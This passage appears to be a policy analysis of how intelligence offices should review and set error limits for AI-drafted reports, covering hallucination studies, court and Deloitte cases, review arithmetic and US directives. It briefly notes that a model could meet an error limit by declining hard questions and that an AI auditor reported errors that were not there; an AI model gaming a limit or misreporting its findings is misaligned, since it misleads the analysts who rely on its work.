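*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed experiments on what makes people notice a model's errors. Citations and visible inconsistencies tended to reduce reliance on wrong answers, but explanations alone could increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. This is probably because a citation makes an answer easier to check, while a fluent explanation may only make it feel complete.

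*Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research that found an exception. Explanations reduced overreliance when checking the answer was easier than doing the task alone. A word-for-word quotation from the port bulletin makes the answer easy to check, but a paragraph of reasoning about the ammonia market doesn't.

Citations also help only if people open them. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), ChatGPT had the highest rates of any system tested, at about 22 per cent for hovering over a reference and 12 per cent for clicking on one, yet satisfaction was high. Effort also matters after people find an error. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people made fewer corrections when correcting the AI took more work. A review screen should therefore show the source passage beside the claim and let people reject a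 claim as quickly as they can accept it.

General warnings about a model's errors do little. In one experiment that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Describing where a system tends to fail worked better, improving error detection in three kinds of task. An office that has measured its model's errors could tell reviewers, for example, that the model often gets dates wrong but seldom invents sources.

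Showing reviewers the model's confidence can also help. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study in which matching a model's explanations to its internal confidence narrowed the gap between users' trust and the model's accuracy. This depends on the confidence being informative, because a high number beside a false claim could easily make a reviewer less careful.

### Analysts and officers

Researchers have rarely studied reviewers in intelligence work. Palmieri and colleagues recommend that analysts keep responsibility for verification, but found that verification was among the least-studied stages of open-source intelligence.

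*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) provides the best military evidence. It compared 236 West Point cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from its wings and tail. They then received advice described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

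In the easier rounds with AI advice, members of the public switched to a wrong answer 9 per cent of the time. The advice was wrong in only about half of those rounds, so they probably did so nearer 18 per cent of the time when the advice was wrong. Cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the public. They were also nearly twice as likely to change an answer when the adviser had supposedly been extensively tested as when it had not, while testing made little difference to the public.

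Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training and knowledge of AI may explain the difference. Skill at the task may also explain it. In the practice rounds the cadets got 77 per cent right and the public 52 per cent, hardly better than guessing, so the public had more reason to take advice. The public survey was also done three years earlier.

Too little trust in a system can be as harmful as too much. According to the paper, the combat system of the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner in 1988, but the crew rejected the identification and shot down the plane.

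Training may help analysts recognise AI-generated images. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports that 32 intelligence analysts became better at telling them from real images after training. Checking written claims is a different skill, so an office would have to test separately whether training improves it.

In 2026, contributors to the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* raised a broader concern about how these tools affect judgment. Edmondson, a senior analyst at the Office of Naval Intelligence, argues in *Judgment Under tempo* that platforms which reward speed and easily read output gradually make it harder to understand a subject deeply or withhold a conclusion. He thinks the damage rarely shows up as an immediate error. If he is right, measuring hallucination rates won't detect it.

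In *ai and expertise*, Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, describes intelligence as a delegation in which decision-makers entrust an intelligence service with observing the world and making sense of it. An analyst who accepts a model's conclusion without checking it has in effect delegated that work again, perhaps without the decision-maker knowing.

Another argument in the journal is that a model influences an analysis before there is a draft to review, by shaping how the analyst frames the question and which hypotheses she considers. Junior analysts may also lose the conversations with mentors that teach them how to think about a problem. Both arguments come from practitioners, and nobody appears to have measured the effects. But a reviewer can check every claim in a report and still miss an explanation that nobody considered.

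### Where review and pairing helped

Human review can work very well. *For the record*, a survey of speech technology in healthcare, reports that it cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. A clinician who was at the appointment can check the note against her memory, an advantage that an intelligence analyst rarely has. Omissions were harder to find than wrong statements. In simulations, editing an AI-drafted note took an average of 4.5 minutes.

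Pairing people with models has had mixed results. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's list of possible diagnoses improved the accuracy of less-experienced doctors but not of specialists, and biased lists greatly reduced the benefit. A 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gave half of 50 doctors access to a model. Those with access scored 76 per cent on diagnostic reasoning and the others scored 74 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without access.

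That model is now old, but the trial still shows why an office should test the analyst and the model together. The accuracy of the pair doesn't follow from the accuracy of either one alone.

### Court filings and the Deloitte refund

Courts provide the largest public record of professionals who didn't check AI output. *AI Hallucination Cases* (Charlotin) is a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on invented material. It had reached 2,334 cases by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026), up from 1,598 in June.

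New cases appear to be falling, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter has 117 so far, and that number will rise. Charlotin mostly credits better models and says there aren't many cases, all things considered. He may well be right about invented cases, but the database can include only errors that somebody noticed. Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, as Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, so fewer involve lawyers than the total suggests.

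In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca*, New York lawyers cited at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When challenged, they submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In 2023 the judge fined them and their firm $5,000 for failing to make sure their filings were accurate and for standing by the fake opinions.

Courts expect whoever files a document to check it, whatever tool produced it. A recent change to Florida's court rules requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Penalties can go beyond a fine. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge barred a California lawyer from representing the plaintiffs in a Massachusetts insurance case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of his opponents'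 costs, after he submitted three filings with inaccurate or fictitious citations.

A Delaware case shows why accuracy needs its own check. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a lawyer who admitted using AI to revise a brief without verifying its citations. His corrected version removed the quotation marks from invented quotations but kept the false descriptions of the cases. A program that looked up case names and compared quotations would have passed the new version.

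Consultants have had the same problem. In 2025, Deloitte Australia partly refunded the A$440,000 that the Australian government had paid for a report. Tadros and Karp (2025), in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*, write that the report contained three academic references that didn't exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment. The revised version removed more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes. The original had been online since July, and an outsider, the Sydney University researcher Chris Rudge, raised the alarm, according to Newsday (2025).

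Deloitte said the changes didn't affect the report's findings or recommendations (Fortune, 2025). If so, the deleted references weren't supporting the findings, although readers of the first version would have assumed they were. A reviewer who looked up the references behind each main finding would probably have discovered both problems.

### The errors that remain

If each claim in a 200-claim report has a 3 per cent chance of being false, the report contains six false claims on average. A reviewer who checks every claim and catches 60 per cent of the false ones leaves 2.4 on average. Each claim has a 0.03 × 0.4 = 1.2 per cent chance of being false and missed, so the chance that no false claim remains is 0.988²⁰⁰, or about 9 per cent.

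A second reviewer who also catches 60 per cent, independently of the first, leaves about one false claim on average, with a 38 per cent chance of leaving none. But reviewers often miss the same errors. Suppose a third of the false claims come from convincing forgeries that no reviewer would catch, and each reviewer catches 90 per cent of the rest. Each still catches 60 per cent overall, but adding reviewers helps much less.

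| Reviewers | False claims left if reviewers are independent | Chance of none | False claims left with shared blind spots | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 2.4 | 9% | 2.4 | 9% |
| **2** | 1.0 | 38% | 2.0 | 13% |
| **3** | 0.4 | 68% | 2.0 | 13% |

Because errors cluster, more reports will be free of them than these figures suggest, and the faulty ones will contain more.

The 60 per cent catch rate may also be too high. A reviewer who caught 30 per cent of false claims, roughly the doctors' rate in the patient-message experiment, would leave an average of 4.2 in the report, with about a 1 per cent chance of leaving none. For a report to have a 95 per cent chance of containing no false claims, a single reviewer would have to catch 99.1 per cent of them. Alternatively, if the reviewer caught 60 per cent, the model could get no more than about one claim in 1,560 wrong.

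If reviewers become less careful as models improve, the errors that reach readers will fall by less than the models' error rates suggest. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. If a model's error rate fell from 3 to 1 per cent of claims but the reviewer's catch rate fell from 60 to 20 per cent, the model would make two-thirds fewer errors, but readers would see only a third fewer, because the errors left after review would fall from 1.2 to 0.8 per cent of claims.

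### Choosing a review design

The table below compares ways of reviewing the same report of 200 claims, assuming that its conclusion depends on 20 of them, that checking a claim takes five minutes and that each reviewer catches 60 per cent of the false claims she checks.

| Design | Reviewers' time | False claims left | Chance that the 20 key claims are all true |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No review** | none | 6.0 | 54% |
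| **One reviewer checks 20 claims at random** | 1.7 hours | 5.6 | 56% |
| **One reviewer checks the 20 key claims** | 1.7 hours | 5.6 | 79% |
| **Two independent reviewers check the 20 key claims** | 3.3 hours | 5.5 | 91% |
| **One reviewer checks all 200 claims** | 16.7 hours | 2.4 | 79% |

Checking by consequence, which covers only the claims the conclusion depends on, protects the conclusion as well as full checking does and takes a tenth of the time. It leaves most errors in background claims uncorrected, and one of these errors may become important if another analyst reuses the claim. Full checking makes sense for short documents in which any error is serious, such as a legal brief with 30 citations. For most reports, having two people check the key claims is a better use of time. The reviewers should choose those claims themselves, because the author may not have noticed which ones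 the argument depends on.

Random sampling is a poor way to find the errors in a single report. A reviewer who checked 20 random claims would find an error in only about 30 per cent of reports like this one. Sampling is useful for tracking quality across many reports. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians evaluated 356 of 7,545 AI-drafted notes and rated each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do. An analytic office could keep a running estimate of its error rate by adding five random claims to each check of key claims.

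None of these designs catches omissions or a badly framed question. To find these, a reviewer can list the essential facts from the file, as specialists do when testing a model for omissions, and write down her own answer before she opens the draft. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that deciding before seeing an AI's recommendation reduces overreliance. The method takes longer, and Liu, Zhou and colleagues warn that such techniques can also make people reject good advice. An office could reserve this method for reports that might set off an irreversible action. If one reviewer starts from the file and another from the draft, they are less likely to miss the same problems.

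An office that uses a model in place of the second reviewer should give it one document at a time and have a program confirm that each passage the model reports is in the text. *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026) tested Gemini 3.0 Pro on 180 errors planted in 60 documents. The model found 50 per cent of the errors when it checked documents one at a time, but only 2.8 per cent when it checked them in large batches. It also reported errors that weren't there.

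An office can also use planted errors to measure how many errors its own reviewers catch. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20, her catch rate is 60 per cent, but the true rate could be anywhere from 39 to 78 per cent. If she catches 60 of 100, the range narrows to 50 to 69 per cent. The office can then estimate how many real errors she misses. For example, if she catches 60 per cent of planted errors and finds nine real ones in a month's reports, the reports probably contained about 15 real errors, of which she missed about six.

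Planting errors works only if they are as hard to find as real ones. Gemini found 75 per cent of absurd insertions but only half of the passages whose meaning the researchers had reversed. The best errors to plant are mistakes the office's model has made, copied into new reports. Someone other than the reviewer must keep a list of them and remove every one before a report goes out, because a planted claim about a nuclear cargo would be as dangerous as a real error if it reached a commander.

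## Setting the standard for acceptance

Reviewers miss some errors, so an office has to decide in advance how many it will accept. ICD 203 is a natural place to look for a limit because American intelligence agencies already have to grade their finished reports against it.

### What the nine tradecraft standards cover

ICD 203 requires analysis to be objective, politically independent, timely and based on all available sources. It also sets nine standards for tradecraft, the methods analysts use. Tests of hallucination, calibration and attribution cover some of these nine standards much better than others.

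| Tradecraft standard | Tested? | What the measures show or miss |
|---|---|---|
| **Describes the quality of sources** | Mostly | Citation checks show whether a source supports a claim. A specialist has to judge whether the report describes the source fairly |
| **Explains uncertainty** | Mostly | Calibration tests the stated likelihood, but not the reasons given for it |
| **Separates information from judgment** | Yes | Graders can label each claim as reported or inferred |
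| **Considers alternatives** | Partly | Calibration tests the probability of each alternative, but can't reveal one the model never considered |
| **Argues clearly and logically** | Partly | Claim checks test the facts behind a conclusion, but not whether it follows from them |
| **Makes accurate judgments** | Partly | Graders can score facts and resolved forecasts, but not judgments that never resolve |
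| **Is relevant to the reader** | No | The reader has to say whether the report helped |
| **Explains changes from earlier judgments** | No | Someone has to compare the report with earlier ones |
| **Uses visual material well** | No | Someone has to look at the charts and maps |

Under the standard on accurate judgments, analysts also should not avoid difficult judgments to reduce the risk of being wrong. A limit on errors alone encourages such avoidance, because a model can meet it by declining hard questions. An office therefore needs a limit on abstentions too.

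The US Air Force has asked researchers for help with this problem. Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards* asks, but does not answer, how anyone can verify that a model meets ICD 203's standards of objectivity, political independence and traceability to sources. Citation checks can test much of traceability, but political independence needs a different test. An evaluator could give the model the same file twice, mention in one run that the minister favours a strike, and see whether the judgment changes.

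*Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) describes what a model would have to do to meet two of the standards, separating information from judgment and considering alternatives. McMahon, a US government analyst then at Harvard's Belfer Center, didn't test a model, but his criteria are specific enough to build a test on. In his example, a surveillance team records that a suspected spy drove through red lights and the wrong way down a one-way street. The model should report those facts separately from any conclusion that the driving was evasive, and cite a source for what counts as evasion. If a later report shows that someone else was driving, the model should revise its conclusion. It should also offer plausible alternatives and explain why each is weaker than the main judgment.

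### Whether the directive has changed for AI

ODNI doesn't appear to have revised ICD 203 for AI. The current text dates from January 2015, and later amendments cover annual training and an ombuds office for complaints about analysis. The Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Community Directives*, a list current in July 2026, includes no replacement.

McMahon proposed adding a paragraph to ICD 203 that would require analysts using generative AI to rely on their own judgment and be able to explain it. ODNI instead put a similar duty in a separate directive, *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which binds the intelligence agencies. Staff remain accountable for analysis they derive from AI and must be able to challenge and reject its findings. Where relevant, agencies must design and deploy AI so that analysts can follow ICD 203 and the sourcing rules in ICD 206. Agencies must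 also tell recipients when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, unless secrecy or operational needs prevent it. The ship report shows why such a notice matters, because it looked like any other intelligence product.

Most of ICD 505, including most of its rules on testing and auditing, doesn't apply to free public chatbots that an agency hasn't modified. If an analyst uses one for unclassified background, ICD 203 still covers her report.

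ICD 505 also told agencies to base their risk rules on National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden issued in 2024. But the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded that memorandum and its associated guidance in June 2026. The new memorandum, issued by President Trump, ordered a policy on governing AI in national security systems within 90 days, by early September, and standard testing methods within 120 days, by early October. Neither appears to be public. ODNI was also writing a policy framework in March, according to Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026), but it was meant to speed up AI adoption, particularly in cybersecurity.

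### What other rules require

NSPM-11 requires national security agencies to test their AI systems and ensure they are reliable. It defines reliability as the ability to "perform as required, without failure, under given conditions", which leaves each agency to decide what it requires. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, argues in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, that the memorandum treats speed and safeguards as joint requirements. He calls its standard precise but adds that a standard is only as good as the means to verify it. An agency that uses AI for analysis must therefore choose a numerical threshold before anyone can verify that a system meets the standard.

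Pentagon policy has the same gap. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by Congress's audit agency, notes that the department's January strategy calls for measuring how new AI affects its missions. A tool can speed up a mission and still be wrong, so this doesn't measure accuracy. GAO also recommends clarifying the roles of the officials who oversee responsible use and addressing their staffing.

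Rules for individual users make them responsible for checking AI output. The Marine Corps' *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* requires users of GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot service, to verify its output before any official use and holds them accountable for the result. The order dates from January 2026 but draws on interim Pentagon guidance from October 2023, according to Semper Admin Portal's *MARADMIN 018/26* (2026). The Department of Energy requires its staff to check output in proportion to the risk and the intended use, and to label any direct AI output that has legal force. Proportionate checking is a sensible principle, but two offices could apply it to the same report and do very different amounts of checking.

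The European Union's AI Act goes further, but not for intelligence agencies, because it excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. For systems that the Act classes as high-risk, Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, stay alert to automation bias and override the output. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the provider must declare that level in the instructions but chooses how to measure it. The high-risk list includes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness and systems that help judges research the law, but not systems used to write a bank's note on a corporate borrower or a law firm's memorandum to a client.

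These duties haven't begun to apply. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses on that list and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

NIST's guidance is voluntary. McMahon cites principles NIST published in 2021 for AI systems that explain their output. One is that a system should operate only when it reaches "sufficient confidence in its output". NIST's newer guidance on evaluation statistics explains how to calculate the uncertainty in a score, but leaves the user to set the pass mark.

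IALEIA's *Intelligence Analysis Standards* (2026) are also advisory. IALEIA, an association of law enforcement analysts, widened this third edition to cover national security, corporate security and financial intelligence. The standards call for human oversight of AI, a record of the model's limitations, attention to automation bias, and AI-assisted work that is reproducible and auditable. They set minimum hours of training, 40 for a basic course and 16 a year after that, but no maximum error rate.

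| Rule | Whom it binds | What it requires on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| **ICD 203** | US intelligence agencies | The most accurate judgments possible with the information available |
| **ICD 505** | US intelligence agencies | Periodic audits and tests for unexpected shifts in performance |
| **NSPM-11** | US national security agencies | Testing, and systems that perform "as required" |
| **Marine Corps order** | Marine Corps users of GenAI.mil | Verification before official use |
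| **Department of Energy policy** | The department's staff | Checks in proportion to risk and use |
| **EU AI Act, Article 15** | Providers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 | An "appropriate" level, which the provider declares |
| **NIST guidance** | Nobody | Sound measurement, with no pass mark |
| **IALEIA standards** | Nobody | Verification of all data before an analyst treats it as accurate |

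None of these rules gives a numerical limit, so each office has to set its own. That is reasonable, because no single number could suit both a country profile and a warning of attack.

### Weighing an error against a delay

The office starts by listing what people will use the model for, who will read each product and what the reader might do as a result. "Drafting" is too broad a category because it includes both country profiles and warnings.

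Suppose the model saves three hours on each report after subtracting review time. For a background summary, each hour saved is worth one hour of an analyst's time, and a faulty summary takes 20 hours to correct. A report that could trigger action is more urgent, so the office values each hour saved at 20 hours of work. But it estimates that one in 100 faulty reports of this kind will lead to a mistaken operation, and it treats the harm from such an operation as equal to losing a million hours of work. The average harm from a faulty action report is therefore equal to losing 10,000 hours.

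The model is worth using if the time it saves outweighs the extra errors it causes:

largest acceptable increase in faulty reports = value of time saved ÷ cost of a faulty report

For the summary, the limit is 3 ÷ 20, or 15 percentage points above the error rate of analysts working without the model. For the action report, it is 60 ÷ 10,000, or 0.6 points. The action report's limit is far stricter because an error in it costs 500 times as much as one in the summary, while a delay costs only 20 times as much.

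The figure of a million hours is a guess, and the limit depends on it. At ten million hours, the acceptable increase falls to 0.06 points. As with the weights for errors, the accountable officials should choose the figure before the test. Some may refuse to equate starting a war with any number of hours, which is reasonable. They can instead forbid the use, or require a person to confirm the key claims every time.

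### Comparing analysts with and without the model

The formula needs an error rate for unaided analysts, which few offices know. An intelligence veteran writing in The Cipher Brief says that, of the thousands of assessments they wrote and edited, only a tiny percentage used the ICD 203 framework. That is one person's recollection, but an office that assumes its analysts follow the directive may hold the model to a standard they don't meet.

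To find the rate, the evaluator takes 300 past requests. For each one, she randomly assigns one analyst to work with the model and another to work without it. Both reports go through the office's normal review. Graders then look for false or unsupported claims without knowing which analyst used the model.

| | Sound without the model | Faulty without the model |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound with the model** | 270 | 6 |
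| **Faulty with the model** | 12 | 12 |

On the same 300 requests, unaided analysts produced 18 faulty reports (6 per cent) and analysts with the model produced 24 (8 per cent). The increase is 2 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.8 to 4.8. Using the same requests for both groups narrows the confidence interval, because some requests are hard for everyone. With the same error rates on two separate sets of 300 requests, the interval would run from −2.1 to 6.1.

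The top of the narrower interval is far below the 15-point limit for summaries but well above the 0.6-point limit for action reports. Even if the model made no difference, the evaluator would need about 6,400 requests to show that any increase was below 0.6 points. Few offices could run a test that large, so most will have to rely on checking the key claims in each action report.

The evaluator should also record how long each report took, because the limits assume a saving of three hours. She should look at each analyst's results as well as the average, which could hide a few analysts who shouldn't use the model without more training. McMahon cites studies in which AI tools improved some knowledge workers' performance, while others relied on them too much and did worse.

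### One set of results, two decisions

The office can now set a limit for each measure. To limit hallucinations, it adds the acceptable increase to the unaided rate of 6 per cent, so up to 21 per cent of summaries and 6.6 per cent of action reports may be faulty after review. If a report has ten claims, reviewers catch 60 per cent of the false ones and a share x of claims is false before review, then:

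share of reports still faulty = 1 − (1 − 0.4x)¹⁰

The model can therefore get up to 5.8 per cent of claims wrong in summaries and 1.7 per cent in action reports. Because errors cluster, these limits are slightly stricter than necessary.

The calibration limit depends on what readers do with the stated confidence. Suppose a commander will act on a claim only if it is at least 80 per cent likely to be true. When the model states 90 per cent, it can be overconfident by up to 10 points without leading him to act on a claim he should have rejected. Readers of summaries look up any claim that is less than 70 per cent likely to be true, so the limit for them is 20 points at the same stated confidence.

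For attribution, suppose a summary has ten citations, a reader needs ten minutes to replace a bad one, and the office will accept 15 minutes of this work per summary. That allows 15 per cent of citations to fail. In an action report, every citation for a key claim must support that claim.

The model passes only if the less favourable end of the 95 per cent confidence interval is within the limit. Without this rule, a model could pass a small test by luck. These results come from the same 300 requests, using 3,000 claims, 200 claims with a stated confidence of 90 per cent, and 400 citations. The interval for false claims assumes a correlation of 0.2 between errors in the same report.

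| Measure | Result | Less favourable end | Limit for summaries | Limit for action reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **False or unsupported claims before review** | 3% | 4.2% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| **Overconfidence at a stated 90%** | 6 points | 12 points | 20 points | 10 points |
| **Citations that don't support the claim** | 8% | 11% | 15% | None for key claims |
| **Increase in faulty reports** | 2 points | 4.8 points | 15 points | 0.6 points |

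The model passes every test for summaries and none for action reports. With a larger sample, it might pass the overconfidence test for action reports, because the measured gap of 6 points is within the limit. No sample can prove that every citation for a key claim will be good, so a person has to open each one.

The office could still use the model to search the files for an action report and have an analyst write the report from the original documents. It could also add a second reviewer, who would catch some of the model's errors. But she would also catch some of the unaided analysts' errors and use up part of the three hours saved, so the evaluator would have to repeat the comparison with two reviewers for each group.

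### When to test again

These results apply to one model, one prompt, one collection of documents and one review method. A change to any of them can alter the error rate. In the tests described earlier, even rewording the request for confidence changed some models' scores by several points. Adding new cables to the collection can also change which passages the search returns.

ICD 505 requires agencies to test for unexpected shifts in performance, but lets each one decide how often. If an agency expects a change that could seriously affect another agency's work, it must give the intelligence community's chief AI officer at least 30 days' notice. NSPM-11 requires agencies to make sure, through contracts or other means, that no company can materially modify a system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. If this works, agencies will know when to retest. A bank or law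 firm may get no warning that a model has changed, so it should use a fixed version where the provider offers one.

After a change to the system, the evaluator can rerun saved requests and compare the new drafts with the old ones. If 100 drafts had no errors before the change and all 100 still have none, the change has probably introduced errors in fewer than 3 per cent of such drafts. She should also run the old version twice to see how much its drafts differ by chance. Some requests should be new, in case the developer or the office has tuned the system to the saved ones.

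The office also needs a check for unannounced changes. Suppose it examines 200 random claims a month, each from a different report. At the tested error rate of 3 per cent, it will find an average of six false claims a month, and 12 or more in only about 2 per cent of months. If the rate rises to 8 per cent, it will find 12 or more in nearly nine months out of ten. Twelve false claims is therefore a reasonable threshold for suspending the model and running the full test again.

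### The dispute over strict limits

Supporters of fast adoption argue that waiting is also dangerous. CIA Director John Ratcliffe says that no approach to new technology is risk-free and that the agency can't risk waiting for one that is (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*). A Pentagon official told reporters that the rules on AI use had been unclear, "so we just blew through that" (TechRadar, *‘Use GenAI.mil, do the best you can’*). More than two-fifths of the department's workers now use GenAI.mil, though the department still expects them to review what they submit.

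The best argument against a strict fixed limit is that it can increase errors. Suppose analysts produced faulty reports 4 per cent of the time with the model and 6 per cent without it. An office with a fixed limit of 2 per cent would reject the model. Its readers would then get two more faulty reports in every hundred than if the office had accepted it, and they would wait longer for their reports.

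The three senators who wrote about the ship incident express "growing concern" in their letter, quoted by IANS, about how far agencies have "prioritized acceleration of AI". The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) makes a related complaint, that NSPM-11 pays "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law. That criticism is about civil liberties more than accuracy, but protecting either depends on somebody enforcing the safeguards.

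A lower error rate doesn't fully resolve these concerns, because an office that works faster may write more reports. At a 6 per cent error rate, 100 reports contain six faulty ones. If the model cuts the rate to 4 per cent but the office writes 300 reports, 12 will be faulty. Analysts who all use the same model may also make the same mistake, so a second report that appears to confirm the first may only repeat its error.

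The case for a loose limit is strong for background summaries, provided the office has compared the model with its own analysts. It is much weaker for reports that could trigger action, because a targeted check takes so little time. In the earlier example, one reviewer could check all the key claims in less than two hours. If that is too long, she can start with the claim that would justify the operation. In the ship case, officials could have checked that claim before the report circulated.
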